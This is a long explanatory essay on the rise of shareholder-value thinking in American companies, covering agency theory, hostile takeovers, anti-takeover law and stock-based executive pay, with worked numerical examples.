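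In *The Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, Jensen (2004) acknowledged that few if any finance professors had discussed with their students what happens when a company's shares become overvalued. This was a large omission, because linking managers' interests to the share price works as intended only if the price is roughly right.

### The remedies that companies chose

Companies adopted the theory's remedies selectively. Dobbin and Jung (2010), in *The misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen*, find that companies took up stock options, cut back to fewer lines of business, borrowed more and appointed outside directors, all of which were supposed to make them more enterprising. They left out executive share ownership and independent boards, two remedies that were supposed to moderate risk.

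An executive who holds options can gain, on average, from a gamble that loses money for shareholders. Suppose a share costs 100, and a gamble will move its price to either 140 or 40 with equal odds. A shareholder loses 10 on average. An executive with an option to buy the share at 100 makes 40 if the gamble succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so gains 20 on average.

Jensen and Meckling had suggested options as a remedy for overly cautious managers. A manager's salary stops if the company fails and grows little if it thrives, so a manager who lives on a salary may avoid risks that shareholders would welcome. Options encourage risk-taking, but an executive who holds no shares has little to lose from taking too much risk. According to Jung and Dobbin, many executives at first fought against the options that later made them extremely wealthy.

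The changes to boards were also partial. In Jung and Dobbin's sample, the share of seats held by outsiders rose from 66% in 1980 to 83% in 2005, and the average board shrank from 11.7 directors to 10.2. Agency theorists also wanted somebody other than the chief executive to chair the board, but the chief executive was chairman at 65% of companies in 1980 and 68% in 2005. In 1996 nearly 80% of directors were not current employees, but fewer than 60% were truly independent. The remaining outsiders had ties to the company, for example as former employees or founders' heirs.

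Agency theory offers a reason for this pattern. Chief executives had a say in how their companies reformed, and most preferred to keep chairing the board. The fund managers who were supposed to press for reform were agents too, and their bonuses depended mainly on the year's gains. Jung and Dobbin argue that fund managers marked down companies with more independent boards because those boards were more likely to change strategy or dismiss the chief executive, which can be expensive in the short run.

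Dobbin and Jung go further and trace both recessions that America had suffered since 2000 directly to these changes. This claim is much harder to establish than what companies adopted. Klein lists competing causes, and greater risk-taking by companies could have made a recession worse without starting it.

### The waste was real

Agency theorists attributed the poor performance of the 1970s to executives who cared more about their companies' stability than about profit. Donaldson and Lorsch's interviews support this claim about motives, because the executives put their companies' survival first.

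Conglomerates are a good example of how managers' pursuit of their own interests could cost shareholders money. An executive whose salary and reputation depend on one company is safer if that company owns a dozen unrelated businesses. Shareholders hardly need this protection, since they can spread their own risks by buying shares in a dozen companies. If the executive pays too much for the businesses or runs them badly, shareholders lose money on diversification they could have arranged cheaply themselves.

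*The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American companies more efficient and rejects the claim that he recanted his ideas in the 2000s.

How much society gained from the improvement depends on what companies cut. An unneeded company aeroplane is a waste on almost any view of what companies are for, since neither workers nor customers benefit from it. But when a company stops paying its workers more than it has to, the shareholders' gain comes from the workers. Either cut can raise the share price and so count as a fall in agency costs.

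Executives could ignore the diagnosis as long as nobody could remove them. Jensen thought takeovers could remove them, and in 1984 he described takeovers in the *Harvard Business Review* as a market in which management teams compete for the right to run companies.

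## Hostile takeovers and the change of the 1980s

The usual method of hostile takeover is a tender offer, in which the bidder bypasses the board and offers to buy shares from shareholders at a set price, normally above the market price. Before the 1980s, executives of large companies had little to fear from such offers, because few bidders could raise enough money to buy a large company. Once financiers found ways to raise the money, an executive's job could depend on the share price.

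### How a low share price attracts a buyer

Jensen's picture of management teams competing to run companies came from the law professor Henry Manne. Manne argued in *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (2009, first published in 1965) that control of a company is itself a valuable asset and that an active market for it exists. He assumed that share prices closely reflect how efficiently managers run their companies. Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains that poor management lowers the share price, which attracts rivals who think they can do better and expect to profit when the price recovers. This gives small shareholders some protection even if they never attend a meeting, because rivals have a reason to replace bad managers.

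Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $60 each. A bidder calculates that the company's divisions would sell separately for $1 billion, or $100 a share. The bidder offers shareholders $80 a share, or $800 million in total, using $100 million of its own money and $700 million of debt. The shareholders accept because the offer is a third more than the market price. The bidder then spends a year selling the divisions.

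| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Received for the divisions | 1,000 |
| Loan repaid | −700 |
| Interest for the year | −80 |
| Left for the bidder | 220 |

The bidder has more than doubled its $100 million. Without debt, it would have turned $800 million into $1,000 million, a gain of 25%. Debt magnifies losses too. If the divisions sold for $850 million, the bidder would be left with $70 million, and if they sold for less than $780 million, it would lose its whole $100 million and the lenders would lose money too.

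We can also work out what share price would have kept the bidder away. If shareholders always demand a third more than the market price $P$, and interest costs $8 a share, the bid is profitable only if

$$\tfrac{4}{3}P + 8 < 100,$$

which means that $P$ must be below $69. At any higher price, the managers are safe from this bidder. They could get there by closing a wasteful division, but anything else that raised the price by $9 would protect them equally well.

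Why would the market value shares at $60 if the assets are worth $100? *Mergers and Takeovers* (Ott and Santoni, 1985) begins with a similar question from the journalist Michael Kinsley, who asked: if a share in the broadcaster CBS was really worth $150, wasn't something wrong with a system that priced it at barely half that until "some buccaneer" came along? On Manne's premise, the gap is the value lost to bad management. The SEC Historical Society gives the example of the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose parts were often worth more than the whole. But investors may also have underestimated the company, or the bidder may expect to profit at the expense of workers or other outsiders.

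When the market underestimates a company, its managers may be doing nothing wrong. They are still at risk of a takeover, because bidders respond to the gap between price and value whatever its cause. Takeovers therefore penalize managers for a low share price, and for bad management only to the extent that it explains the price.

### Free cash flow and junk bonds

In 1986, Jensen gave a more specific account of where waste was likely to occur. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere for the same risk. Shareholders would like to have this cash, but managers may prefer to keep it. A larger company brings them more power and often more pay, and with plenty of cash they don't have to persuade investors to fund their plans.

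Suppose a company brings in $100 million a year and has good uses for $40 million. Its managers spend the other $60 million on a new business that will earn $3 million a year indefinitely. If investors can earn 10% elsewhere, that income is worth $30 million, so the managers have destroyed half of what they spent. The new business may well still be profitable in the accounts, and the company has grown.

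Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price rises of the 1970s had left oil companies with a great deal of cash when, in his view, the industry needed to shrink. Many kept exploring for oil even though the returns did not justify the cost, and some bought unrelated businesses. Mobil, for example, bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.

Jensen thought debt could solve the problem. Managers who promise a higher dividend can cut it later, but if they stop paying interest, lenders can force the company into bankruptcy. If the company in the example borrows $600 million at 10% and pays it out to shareholders, the interest uses up the spare $60 million every year. Debt used to finance a takeover would therefore also discipline whoever ran the company afterwards. But a company with no spare cash may fail in a recession, and Jensen did not recommend heavy debt for growing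 companies with many good projects and little cash. He restated the theory in a paper for *The Merger Boom*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference volume edited by Browne and Rosengren.

Much of the debt was junk bonds, which pay high interest because credit-rating agencies consider them risky. Michael Milken, of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, built the market for these bonds, and from the mid-1980s they allowed bidders to bid for companies much larger than their own. Cheffins recounts that by 1988 *Newsweek* was telling readers that hardly any company was too big or venerable to be a target.

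According to the SEC Historical Society, the annual value of corporate acquisitions rose from $43 billion in 1979 to $246 billion in 1988. Those totals include friendly mergers, and by many measures the number of hostile bids was small. But a bid for one company could alarm executives at many others. *Business Week* observed in 1985 that a company was safe only if its shares sold for close to their full value.

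### When the objective changed

The phrase "shareholder value" was rare before the takeover wave. Cheffins reports that 1983 was the first year in which more than two American public companies used it in their annual reports. More than 50 did so by 1985, and 30% of public companies did by 1989. The *Wall Street Journal* used the phrase in 10 articles from 1980 to 1982, then in 13 in 1983, 26 in 1984, 76 in 1985 and 113 in 1986.

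These counts show only when companies changed their stated objective, and a company can adopt a fashionable phrase without changing any decision. As for the objective that guided decisions, Donaldson and Lorsch found in their 1983 book that executives were unconcerned about the current share price. In the same year Thomas Whisler, a management professor who had interviewed many outside directors, reported that they knew they were officially there to act for the shareholders, but regarded this as "a rhetorical convenience" and thought they were really maximizing the economic value of the company.

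Within a few years, the press was describing different behaviour. In 1984 the *New York Times* reported a new emphasis on share prices and attributed it largely to the fear of unwelcome bids. *Business Week* reported in 1985 that companies were reorganizing their balance sheets and buying back shares to lift the price. The head of Procter & Gamble complained in 1987 that takeovers had made maximizing "immediate shareholder value" look like the basic purpose of a business. He had an interest in blaming takeovers, but he also faced these pressures in his own job. Nobody seems to have repeated Donaldson and Lorsch's interviews with the same companies later in the decade, which would have been the best test. Still, the reports are fairly consistent in describing a change in priorities between about 1984 and 1987.

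The Business Roundtable's statements reflected the change about a decade late. Its chairman defended its 1981 call for balance in the *New York Times*, writing that the theory of considering only the shareholder had been left behind in "old economic dissertations". In 1990 it still wanted directors to weigh the interests of all stakeholders carefully. It did not declare until 1997 that the paramount duty of managers and boards was to stockholders.

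The Roundtable may have taken its 1990 position for practical reasons, since a duty to all stakeholders gives a board more grounds for rejecting a bid that shareholders would accept. Nell Minow, a shareholder activist, called the 1990 document "a wiring diagram for CEO monarchy".

### Rival explanations

Friedman's 1970 essay is the most popular explanation for the change, but it fits the dates worst because it appeared more than a dozen years earlier. Cheffins adds that the essay contains little about share prices, never uses the word "maximize", and does not mention the quarterly earnings targets that later preoccupied executives. The essay could still have had a slow influence, through students who later became executives, but that would not explain why priorities changed so abruptly in the mid-1980s.

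Agency theory fits the dates better, because Jensen was presenting it to managers just as companies began to talk about shareholder value. Institutional investors were also gaining influence, but on their own they seem to have done little to change companies in these years. Cheffins finds that most of them chose not to intervene in the companies they held shares in.

Stock market analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors, are another possible cause of the change. Investors' services started collecting analysts' quarterly forecasts in the 1970s, and investors began using them regularly to judge managers in the 1980s. The expectation that a company must meet its forecast every quarter became very powerful only in the 1990s, so analysts explain what shareholder value turned into better than they explain how it began.

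The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Dirk Zorn combined several of these explanations in a 2005 article, *Corporate Malfeasance and the Myth of Shareholder Value*. They argued that takeover specialists, fund managers and analysts each gained from a new idea of how to run a company, and helped persuade executives that the idea was in everyone's interest. For example, takeover specialists made money by breaking up conglomerates and presented this as a gain in efficiency. Analysts favoured companies with a single line of business because they were easier to forecast.

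Cheffins argues that takeovers were the decisive cause. He cites the timing and the testimony of people at the time, who repeatedly mentioned fear of a takeover bid to explain the new interest in share prices. Takeovers also provide a motive that the other explanations lack, since an executive could ignore a professor or a pension fund much more easily than an offer that shareholders were about to accept.

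The timing of the change cannot show whether takeovers mattered more than the conditions that made them possible. Bidders needed shareholders who were willing to sell, and fund managers under pressure to show good returns usually were. Bidders also needed some respectability, which they got from economists who said that takeovers disciplined bad managers. All of these developments reached their height within a few years of each other, so the pattern in the annual reports would be much the same whether one of them mattered most or all were necessary. They probably worked together. Takeovers threatened managers, while the growth of institutional shareholding made the threat easier to carry out and agency theory made it harder to condemn.

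Takeovers also cannot explain why the new objective lasted. Hostile bids fell sharply after 1989, but corporate America did not "slack off again", as the *New York Times* had suggested in early 1990 that it might. Cheffins attributes this mostly to pay tied to the share price.

### Courts and legislatures come to the managers' aid

Bidders in the early 1980s often used two-tier offers, which could pressure shareholders into selling for less than their shares were worth. Suppose a share is worth $60. A bidder offers $65 in cash for 51% of the shares, and announces that once in control it will force out the remaining shareholders at $45. The average price is about $55, so shareholders as a group would do better to refuse. But a shareholder who holds out while the others sell gets only $45. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, describes this as a prisoner's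 dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

T. Boone Pickens, the best-known corporate raider of the period, made such an offer for the oil company Unocal in 1985. His company, Mesa Petroleum, already owned about 13% of Unocal and offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It proposed to pay the remaining shareholders in debt securities that Unocal's board regarded as junk bonds. Unocal responded by offering to buy back shares from every shareholder except Mesa, paying with debt worth $72 a share.

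In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed directors to fight a hostile bid by offering to buy back shares from shareholders other than the bidder. The court's decisions matter most because so many large companies are incorporated in Delaware. It held that directors who resist a bid must have reasonable grounds to believe that it threatens the company, and that their response must be reasonable in relation to the threat. In judging the threat, they may consider the effect on employees, customers, lenders and perhaps the wider community. The following year, the federal securities regulator banned offers that exclude one shareholder, but the court's test remained.

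A few months later, the court limited this freedom in the Revlon case. Revlon's directors were resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman, and agreed instead to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little for $57.25 a share. They also gave Forstmann Little an option to buy two Revlon divisions cheaply if another bidder won. The deal also protected Revlon's lenders. Pantry Pride then offered $58. The court blocked the deal, ruling that once the sale or break-up of the company had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price, and they could no longer favour lenders at the shareholders' expense.

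The two rulings made the directors' legal objective depend on the situation. A board could consider people other than shareholders, and the long run, if it wanted to keep the company independent, but if it was selling the company, it had to maximize what shareholders received for their shares.

Boards gained a more powerful defence in November 1985, when the same court upheld the poison pill in *Moran v. Household International*. A poison pill gives every shareholder except a hostile bidder the right to buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $60 each, and a bidder passes the limit by acquiring 20 of them. The other shareholders can then buy one new share for $30 for each of the 80 shares they hold. If they all do so, the bidder's stake drops from 20% to 11%, and each share is worth about $47. Few bidders would knowingly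 trigger the pill, so they have to negotiate with the board or try to replace it.

State legislatures also intervened, often on behalf of a particular company. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, list 49 anti-takeover laws that at least 46 named companies helped promote. When Mesa announced plans to buy a stake in Boeing in July 1987, legislators in Washington, Boeing's home state, met in special session and passed a law within two weeks. Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's law.

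States had begun passing such laws before the takeover wave. By 1982, laws in 38 states could delay a bid for months, but in June of that year the US Supreme Court struck down Illinois's law in *Edgar v. MITE*, which in effect invalidated the others. States tried again with laws that applied only to companies incorporated in that state. The Supreme Court accepted one type in 1987, and a federal appeals court accepted another, the business combination law, in 1989. A commentator on the second decision suggested that the law was constitutional but bad economic policy.

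A business combination law stops a bidder who has bought a large stake from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board approved beforehand. The bidder in the earlier example needed to sell the divisions within a year to repay $700 million of debt. A three-year wait would cost $240 million in interest, more than the $200 million gap between the price paid and the value of the assets. The company's profits might cover some of the interest, but lenders would probably be reluctant to take the risk.

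Cheffins attributes the end of the wave to these laws, the court rulings and the temporary collapse of the junk-bond market. The timing suggests that the shortage of money was important. The value of acquisitions kept rising for three years after the *Moran* ruling, whereas hostile bids dried up around the time Drexel went bankrupt, in February 1990.

### Anti-takeover laws as natural experiments

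If fear of takeovers made executives serve shareholders, executives protected from takeovers should have behaved differently. State anti-takeover laws offer a better test of this than defences companies adopted themselves, because a law protects every company incorporated in the state, including those that never asked for it. A company may adopt its own defences when its managers expect trouble, so simply comparing companies with and without defences would be misleading.

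Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used business combination laws in this way. They relied on the fact that a company's state of incorporation is a legal formality and often has nothing to do with where its factories are. Consider two factories in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories face the same local economy, but only the first company gained protection from takeovers. If wages rose by 5% at the first factory and by 3.7% at the second, the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 1.3%. In general terms, with $\Delta$ standing for the change from before the law to after it,

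$$\text{effect} = \Delta\,\text{protected} - \Delta\,\text{unprotected}.$$

The study applied this method to about 224,000 yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1976 and 1995, and thirty states passed business combination laws during that time. The wage figure of 1.3% is the actual estimate for production workers. A separate set of data on head offices and similar workplaces showed white-collar pay rising by about 4%. The other results were less favourable to the companies' managers:

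| Outcome | Estimated effect of the law | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a plant closes or is sold in a given year | down about 2 percentage points | 9% |
| Chance that a plant is new to the company that year | down about 2 percentage points | 6–7% |
| Productivity rank within the industry | down just over 1 percentile | – |
| Return on capital | down about 0.8 percentage points | 21% |

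The companies did not grow, which counts against the common idea that managers left to themselves will build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing an old plant means confronting a union, and opening a new one means hard work and possibly quarrels with colleagues. Paying higher wages may also help managers avoid conflict. The fall in productivity matters to their argument because, without it, the laws might only have moved money from shareholders to workers.

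Most of these changes appeared only after the laws passed, which suggests that the laws caused them. But some of the estimates depend on how the comparison is made. The fall in return on capital almost disappears when the calculation allows for large and small plants having good and bad years at different times. The rise in production workers' wages remains, but is no longer statistically significant, when the comparison includes only states that eventually passed a law.

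Karpoff and Wittry raised a more basic objection in a 2015 draft, later published as *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018). They argued that the study had misjudged which companies were protected, and when. For example, the study treated Massachusetts companies as exposed to takeovers from 1976 until 1989, when the state passed its business combination law. But one of the early anti-takeover laws had protected them strongly until the Supreme Court's decision in 1982, and they had gained another type of protection in 1987. Some also had defences of their own. If profits differ before and after 1989, it is hard to know whether more or less protection explains the difference.

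Karpoff and Wittry also pointed out that a law is hardly an outside event for a company that lobbied for it. They re-ran tests from earlier studies on seven financial outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt, with and without adjustments for other laws, court rulings and lobbying. Business combination laws had a statistically significant effect on all seven outcomes before the adjustments, but four of those effects, including the one on profitability, became insignificant after them.

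Protection from takeovers may still be harmful. In the adjusted tests, companies covered by some of the other laws, such as those authorizing poison pills, were less profitable. So were companies covered by business combination laws once the 1989 appeals court decision had settled that those laws were constitutional. Karpoff and Wittry did not re-examine wages or the opening and closing of plants, so their criticism could also apply to the more distinctive findings of the "quiet life" study but does not refute them.

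Baker goes further and finds little evidence that the laws had any material effect on companies. Part of the problem is that states passed their laws in different years, so the usual method sometimes compares newly protected companies with companies that gained protection earlier. Suppose a law raises wages by 1% in its first year and another 1% in its second. A company in its first year of protection would then show the same increase as one in its second year, so comparing the two would make the law appear to have no effect. With other patterns, the error can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. Baker uses newer methods that avoid such comparisons.

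The legal explanation for his result is the "shadow pill". A board can adopt a poison pill at short notice, so a company without one is nearly as well protected as a company with one. After 1985, a business combination law would have added little to the protection that Delaware companies already had. Karpoff and Wittry disagree, partly because directors who use a pill can face consequences.

If Baker is right, these laws hardly changed the threat of takeover, so they are a poor way to measure how that threat affected managers. Takeovers could still have had a large effect before boards could rely on the poison pill. The main evidence for those years is still what executives said and did at the time, including the effort companies like Greyhound made to get the laws passed.

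## Pay tied to the share price

Pay–performance sensitivity is the change in an executive's wealth for a given change in shareholders' wealth. If a chief executive gains $10 whenever shareholders gain $1,000, the sensitivity is 1%. During the takeover wave, executives had reason to fear a low share price, but most owned too little of their companies to gain much from a high one. In the 1990s, after hostile bids had become rare, companies began to pay executives largely in options and shares, which gave them much more to gain from a high share price.

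### Three dollars in a thousand

*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate counted pay, options, the executive's own shares and the risk of dismissal, and most of the $3.25 came from the shares. Salary and bonus alone changed by only 2 cents, according to Tevlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve. In a companion article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Jensen and Murphy estimated how closely wealth followed shareholders' wealth for each chief executive of the 250 largest American public companies, using pay surveys that *Forbes* published from 1975 to 1989.

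Kevin Murphy recalls on ProMarket that he and Jensen thought of the measure as an "effective ownership share", like the fraction of the company that the founder keeps in Jensen and Meckling's model. A typical chief executive was like a founder who had sold all but a third of 1% of the company. If such an executive spent $10 million of the company's money on an aeroplane that did nothing for shareholders, the executive's own wealth would fall by only $32,500. Jensen and Murphy concluded that incentives this weak would give executives little reason to choose good projects and turn down bad ones.

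They blamed politics. Public companies have to disclose what they pay their executives, so unions, journalists and members of Congress can attack a board that promises someone a fortune for good results. They noted that pay had been more sensitive to performance in the 1930s, and that it was less sensitive at large, visible companies. Tevlin found these facts suggestive but hardly conclusive. Frydman and Saks (2010) further weakened the comparison with the 1930s in *Executive Compensation*, for which they collected data on executives' shares and options going back to 1936. Earlier comparisons over such long periods had ignored changes in the value of those holdings. When Frydman and Saks included them, they found that the link between executives' wealth and company performance was about as strong in the 1930s as in the early 1980s.

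Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, disputed the view that pay and performance were almost unrelated. They followed the chief executives of the largest American companies for 15 years and counted gains and losses on their shares and options as compensation. In 1994, a 1% rise in a company's value went with a 3.9% rise in the median executive's compensation. Estimates that ignored these holdings had put the figure at about 0.1%. An executive gained an extra $1.8 million if the company's shares did better than 70% of others rather than 50%.

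Jensen and Murphy had also counted shares and options, so the disagreement is largely about which measure to use. At a company worth $4 billion, a sensitivity of $3.25 per $1,000 means that a 10% rise in value makes the chief executive $1.3 million richer. That is a tiny part of the $400 million that shareholders gain, but a lot of money for one person. The fraction matters more for decisions with a fixed cost, such as buying the aeroplane, while the dollar amount matters more for decisions that affect the value of the whole company, such as whether to enter a new market.

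Incentives did become stronger. Hall and Liebman found that sensitivity rose between two and nearly seven times from 1980 to 1994, depending on the measure, because companies granted more options and executives' existing shares gained value. Frydman and Saks date the change to the mid-1980s. Sensitivity had been roughly constant for the previous thirty years, apart from a dip in the 1970s, but they do not think the sums involved were trivial even then. Yet many executives of that period took little interest in the share price, so owning some shares was evidently not enough to make it their objective.

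### What an option pays

Suppose a board wants to give its chief executive a package worth $8 million when the company's shares trade at $50. It could grant 160,000 shares, or 400,000 options to buy shares at $50 at any time in the next ten years. Each option has value on the day of the grant, assumed here to be $20, because the share price has a good chance of rising over ten years.

| Later share price | Value of 160,000 shares | Gain from 400,000 options |
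|---|---|---|
| $25 | $4 million | 0 |
| $50 | $8 million | 0 |
| $75 | $12 million | $10 million |
| $100 | $16 million | $20 million |

If the price doubles, the options gain more than the shares. If it halves, shareholders lose half their money. The executive's options then pay nothing, but they also cost nothing, so the executive loses a valuable prospect rather than money. A further fall from $25 to $10 would do no more harm to an executive who owns only options.

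In *Six Challenges In Designing Equity-Based Pay*, Hall (2003) favored shares that vest slowly, so that executives must wait years before they can sell them. These shares keep some value when the price drops, so the executive still has a reason to stay and to care about the price. Executives also value them more per dollar of cost to shareholders.

Options reward a rise in the share price whatever its cause. If the whole stock market rises by half and this company's shares rise with it, the executive in the example makes $10 million for an average performance. Ordinary options also aren't adjusted for dividends. A dividend of $1 a share tends to lower the share price by about $1, so shareholders are no worse off but the options are less valuable.

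### How pay replaced the threat of takeover

In the early 1990s, the boards of General Motors, IBM, Kodak and several other large companies replaced their chief executives, partly because investors had lobbied them to. Cheffins thinks contemporaries made too much of these signs that boards and institutional investors would take over the job of disciplining executives. A 1999 study of a large sample of institutional owners found that most were passive, and the accounting scandals of the early 2000s took many directors by surprise.

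Investors and boards had more effect on how companies paid their executives. In 1991, shareholders campaigned to make the conglomerate ITT link its chief executive's pay to its performance, and *Fortune* thought the ugly publicity had probably frightened many other companies into changing their practices. Directors became convinced that options were the surest way to give managers the same interests as shareholders. Shares and options rose from 20% of chief executives' pay at large public companies in 1990 to 60% in 1999.

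In 1993, Congress accidentally helped tie executive pay to the share price when it tried to restrain that pay through section 162(m) of the tax code. *When the Tax Break Breaks* (2026) ranks the rule among the most significant attempts to influence pay through taxation. It stopped public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year for each top executive's pay from their taxable profits, but it exempted pay that depended on performance. Ordinary stock options qualified for the exemption, but shares that an executive earned simply by staying at the company did not.

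A company that paid its chief executive a salary of $3 million could no longer deduct $2 million of it, which at the corporate tax rate of 35% cost the company an extra $700,000 in tax. If it paid $1 million in salary and the rest in options, it avoided the extra tax. Congress repealed this exemption in 2017, as The Tax Adviser's *How 2017 Tax Overhaul Changed Sec. 162(m)* explains.

Murphy and Jensen came to believe that the boom in options was largely an unintended consequence of laws like this one. The rule probably helped, but the boom had already begun. In Frydman and Saks's sample of 101 large companies, options rose from 11% of chief executives' pay in the 1970s to 19% in the 1980s. An earlier tax change suggests that a tax advantage isn't enough to cause a boom. In 1950 Congress let executives pay much less tax on options than on cash, and within five years more than 40% of the companies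 in the sample had set up an option plan. But in a typical year of the 1950s, only 16% of top executives received any options.

Accounting rules also made options look free. For most of this period, a company could grant them without recording an expense or paying cash, and Murphy says directors too often assumed they cost almost nothing. But when an executive uses an option to buy a $100 share for $50, the other shareholders bear the $50 difference.

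In their *Harvard Business Review* article, Jensen and Murphy had recommended more share-based pay, larger rewards and penalties in cash pay, and a greater risk of dismissal. Murphy admits that he and Jensen naively expected options to replace some salary and bonus. Instead, companies added options to packages that were already competitive, and chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies tripled in less than a decade, after inflation.

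Frydman and Saks's figures show how unusual this was:

| Period | Median chief executive's pay ($ million, 2000 prices) | Options as average share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.97 | 4% |
| 1960s | 0.99 | 7% |
| 1970s | 1.17 | 11% |
| 1980s | 1.81 | 19% |
| 1990s | 4.09 | 32% |
| 2000–2005 | 9.20 | 37% |

Companies later moved from options towards shares, especially after a 2006 rule required them to record options as an expense. By 2017 stock compensation averaged almost three-quarters of chief executives' pay at large companies.

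In the middle of this change, the Business Roundtable issued its 1997 statement, which put stockholders first and treated other stakeholders' interests as relevant only "as a derivative of the duty to stockholders." On this view, a company should train its workers if training raises profits, and the benefit to the workers is not a reason in itself. The association's members were chief executives, and many of them had acquired large personal stakes in the share price since its 1990 call for balance. Those stakes gave them little reason to resist the doctrine, though this doesn't prove that the money changed their minds.

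### Efficient contracts or managers' power?

Economists who see high pay as efficient contracting think boards pay what they must to attract and motivate good managers. An executive who can add 1% to a company's value is worth $10 million to a company valued at $1 billion, and $100 million to one valued at $10 billion, so companies should bid more for the same talent as they grow. They also have to compensate executives for risk. Frydman and Saks cite calculations that an executive whose wealth is tied up in one company may value an option at anywhere from 2% to 72% of its estimated market value. Total pay must therefore rise if options replace salary.

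The same discount makes options an expensive way to pay people. Hall and Murphy (2003) concluded in *The Trouble with Stock Options* that companies granted too many options to too many people, mostly below the top level.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued instead that executives have power over the boards that set their pay, and use it to get more than they would in an honest negotiation. Such executives would prefer kinds of pay that shareholders find hard to see or value, which could explain the popularity of options.

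Some of the evidence fits this view. Bebchuk and Grinstein, in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, estimated that average pay in 2003 would have been only about half of what it was if pay had kept its 1993 relationship to company size, performance and industry. Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2009) found that companies whose chief executive took a larger share of the top executives' pay tended to have lower market values. Those chief executives were also more likely to receive options dated at the month's lowest share price. If the price was $40 on that day and is $50 now, each option starts with a gain of $10. A weak company may have other reasons to pay its chief executive far more than its other top executives, but the option dates are harder to explain innocently.

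The long-run data fit neither view well. Executive pay hardly moved between the 1940s and the 1970s although companies grew considerably, and a market for talent should have raised pay as companies grew. But boards in those decades were, if anything, weaker than later ones, so managers had at least as much power to overpay themselves and apparently didn't use it. The Cato Institute's *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* reports that average pay after inflation was roughly the same in 2010 as in 1998, with options valued when boards granted them. In *The Politics of Pay* (2018), Murphy and Jensen offered a third explanation, that nearly a century of regulation has damaged the way companies pay executives.

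No single explanation seems to cover the whole period. Frydman and Saks suggest looking for something that changed around the 1970s, such as social norms. In 1960, for example, an executive who could have demanded five times as much pay might have been embarrassed to ask.

Setting pay by comparison with other companies may also have weakened the incentives that were supposed to justify it. *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* (Ferrari, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that match their rivals' pay regardless of performance. If such a company grants its chief executive $10 million in shares every year, the grant contains 100,000 shares when the price is $100. If the price then halves, the next grant contains 200,000 shares, and if it doubles, the next grant contains only 50,000. The executive gets more shares after a bad year and fewer after a good one, so in the long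 run their wealth depends less on the share price than the size of the grants suggests.

### The trouble with rewarding one task

A year after Jensen and Murphy complained that incentives were too weak, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why weak incentives are sometimes best. They considered an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

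In a simple version, the agent divides effort between a measured task, $m$, and an unmeasured one, $u$. The agent receives a salary plus a bonus $b$ for each unit of measured effort:

$$\text{pay} = \text{salary} + b\,m.$$

Both tasks are equally tiring, and the agent likes the job enough to put in 10 units of effort without a bonus. Suppose the work is worth $m \times u$ to the principal, where $m$ and $u$ are the effort put into the measured and unmeasured tasks, so neither task is useful without the other. With no bonus, the agent doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will split it evenly if asked, which produces a value of $5 \times 5 = 25$. Any bonus makes the measured task better paid, so the agent works harder than before but only on that task, and the value falls to zero.

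A fixed salary is therefore best, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk, when the unmeasured task is essential, the two tasks compete for the same effort, and the agent will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. The builder could finish sooner by being careless, and the homeowner may not notice. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do include a bonus for finishing on time.

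Usually a bonus only draws away part of the agent's effort. Let $V_m$ and $V_u$ be the value to the principal of one more unit of each kind of effort, and suppose each extra unit of measured effort displaces $k$ units of unmeasured effort. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

$$b = V_m - kV_u.$$

If $V_m$ is $100, $V_u$ is $150 and $k$ is one half, the bonus should be $25, even though the measured work is worth $100. If $k$ rises to two thirds, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the bonus should be more than $100. When the measure is noisy, agents who dislike risk should get even weaker incentives.

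Another solution is to let the agent own whatever is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains such as McDonald's. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales and pay its costs from that, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus could lead a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant to raise this month's sales, but a franchisee has less reason to do this because they would be damaging their own property.

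Defenders of share-based pay could say that it makes the chief executive more like the franchisee. A share price reflects much more than monthly sales do, because investors try to take account of everything that will affect the company's future cash. If they succeeded, the price would leave out only things that don't affect that cash, such as pollution the company never has to pay for. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, shareholders would then have no reason to avoid strong incentives, though the company's neighbours would still have good reason to object to them.

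The case for weak incentives also depends on what executives do when their pay isn't tied to results. In the model, an agent on a fixed salary willingly divides their effort as the principal wishes. Agency theorists expected real managers to put some of that effort into their own comfort or into acquiring other companies, and the conglomerates of the 1960s suggest they were partly right.

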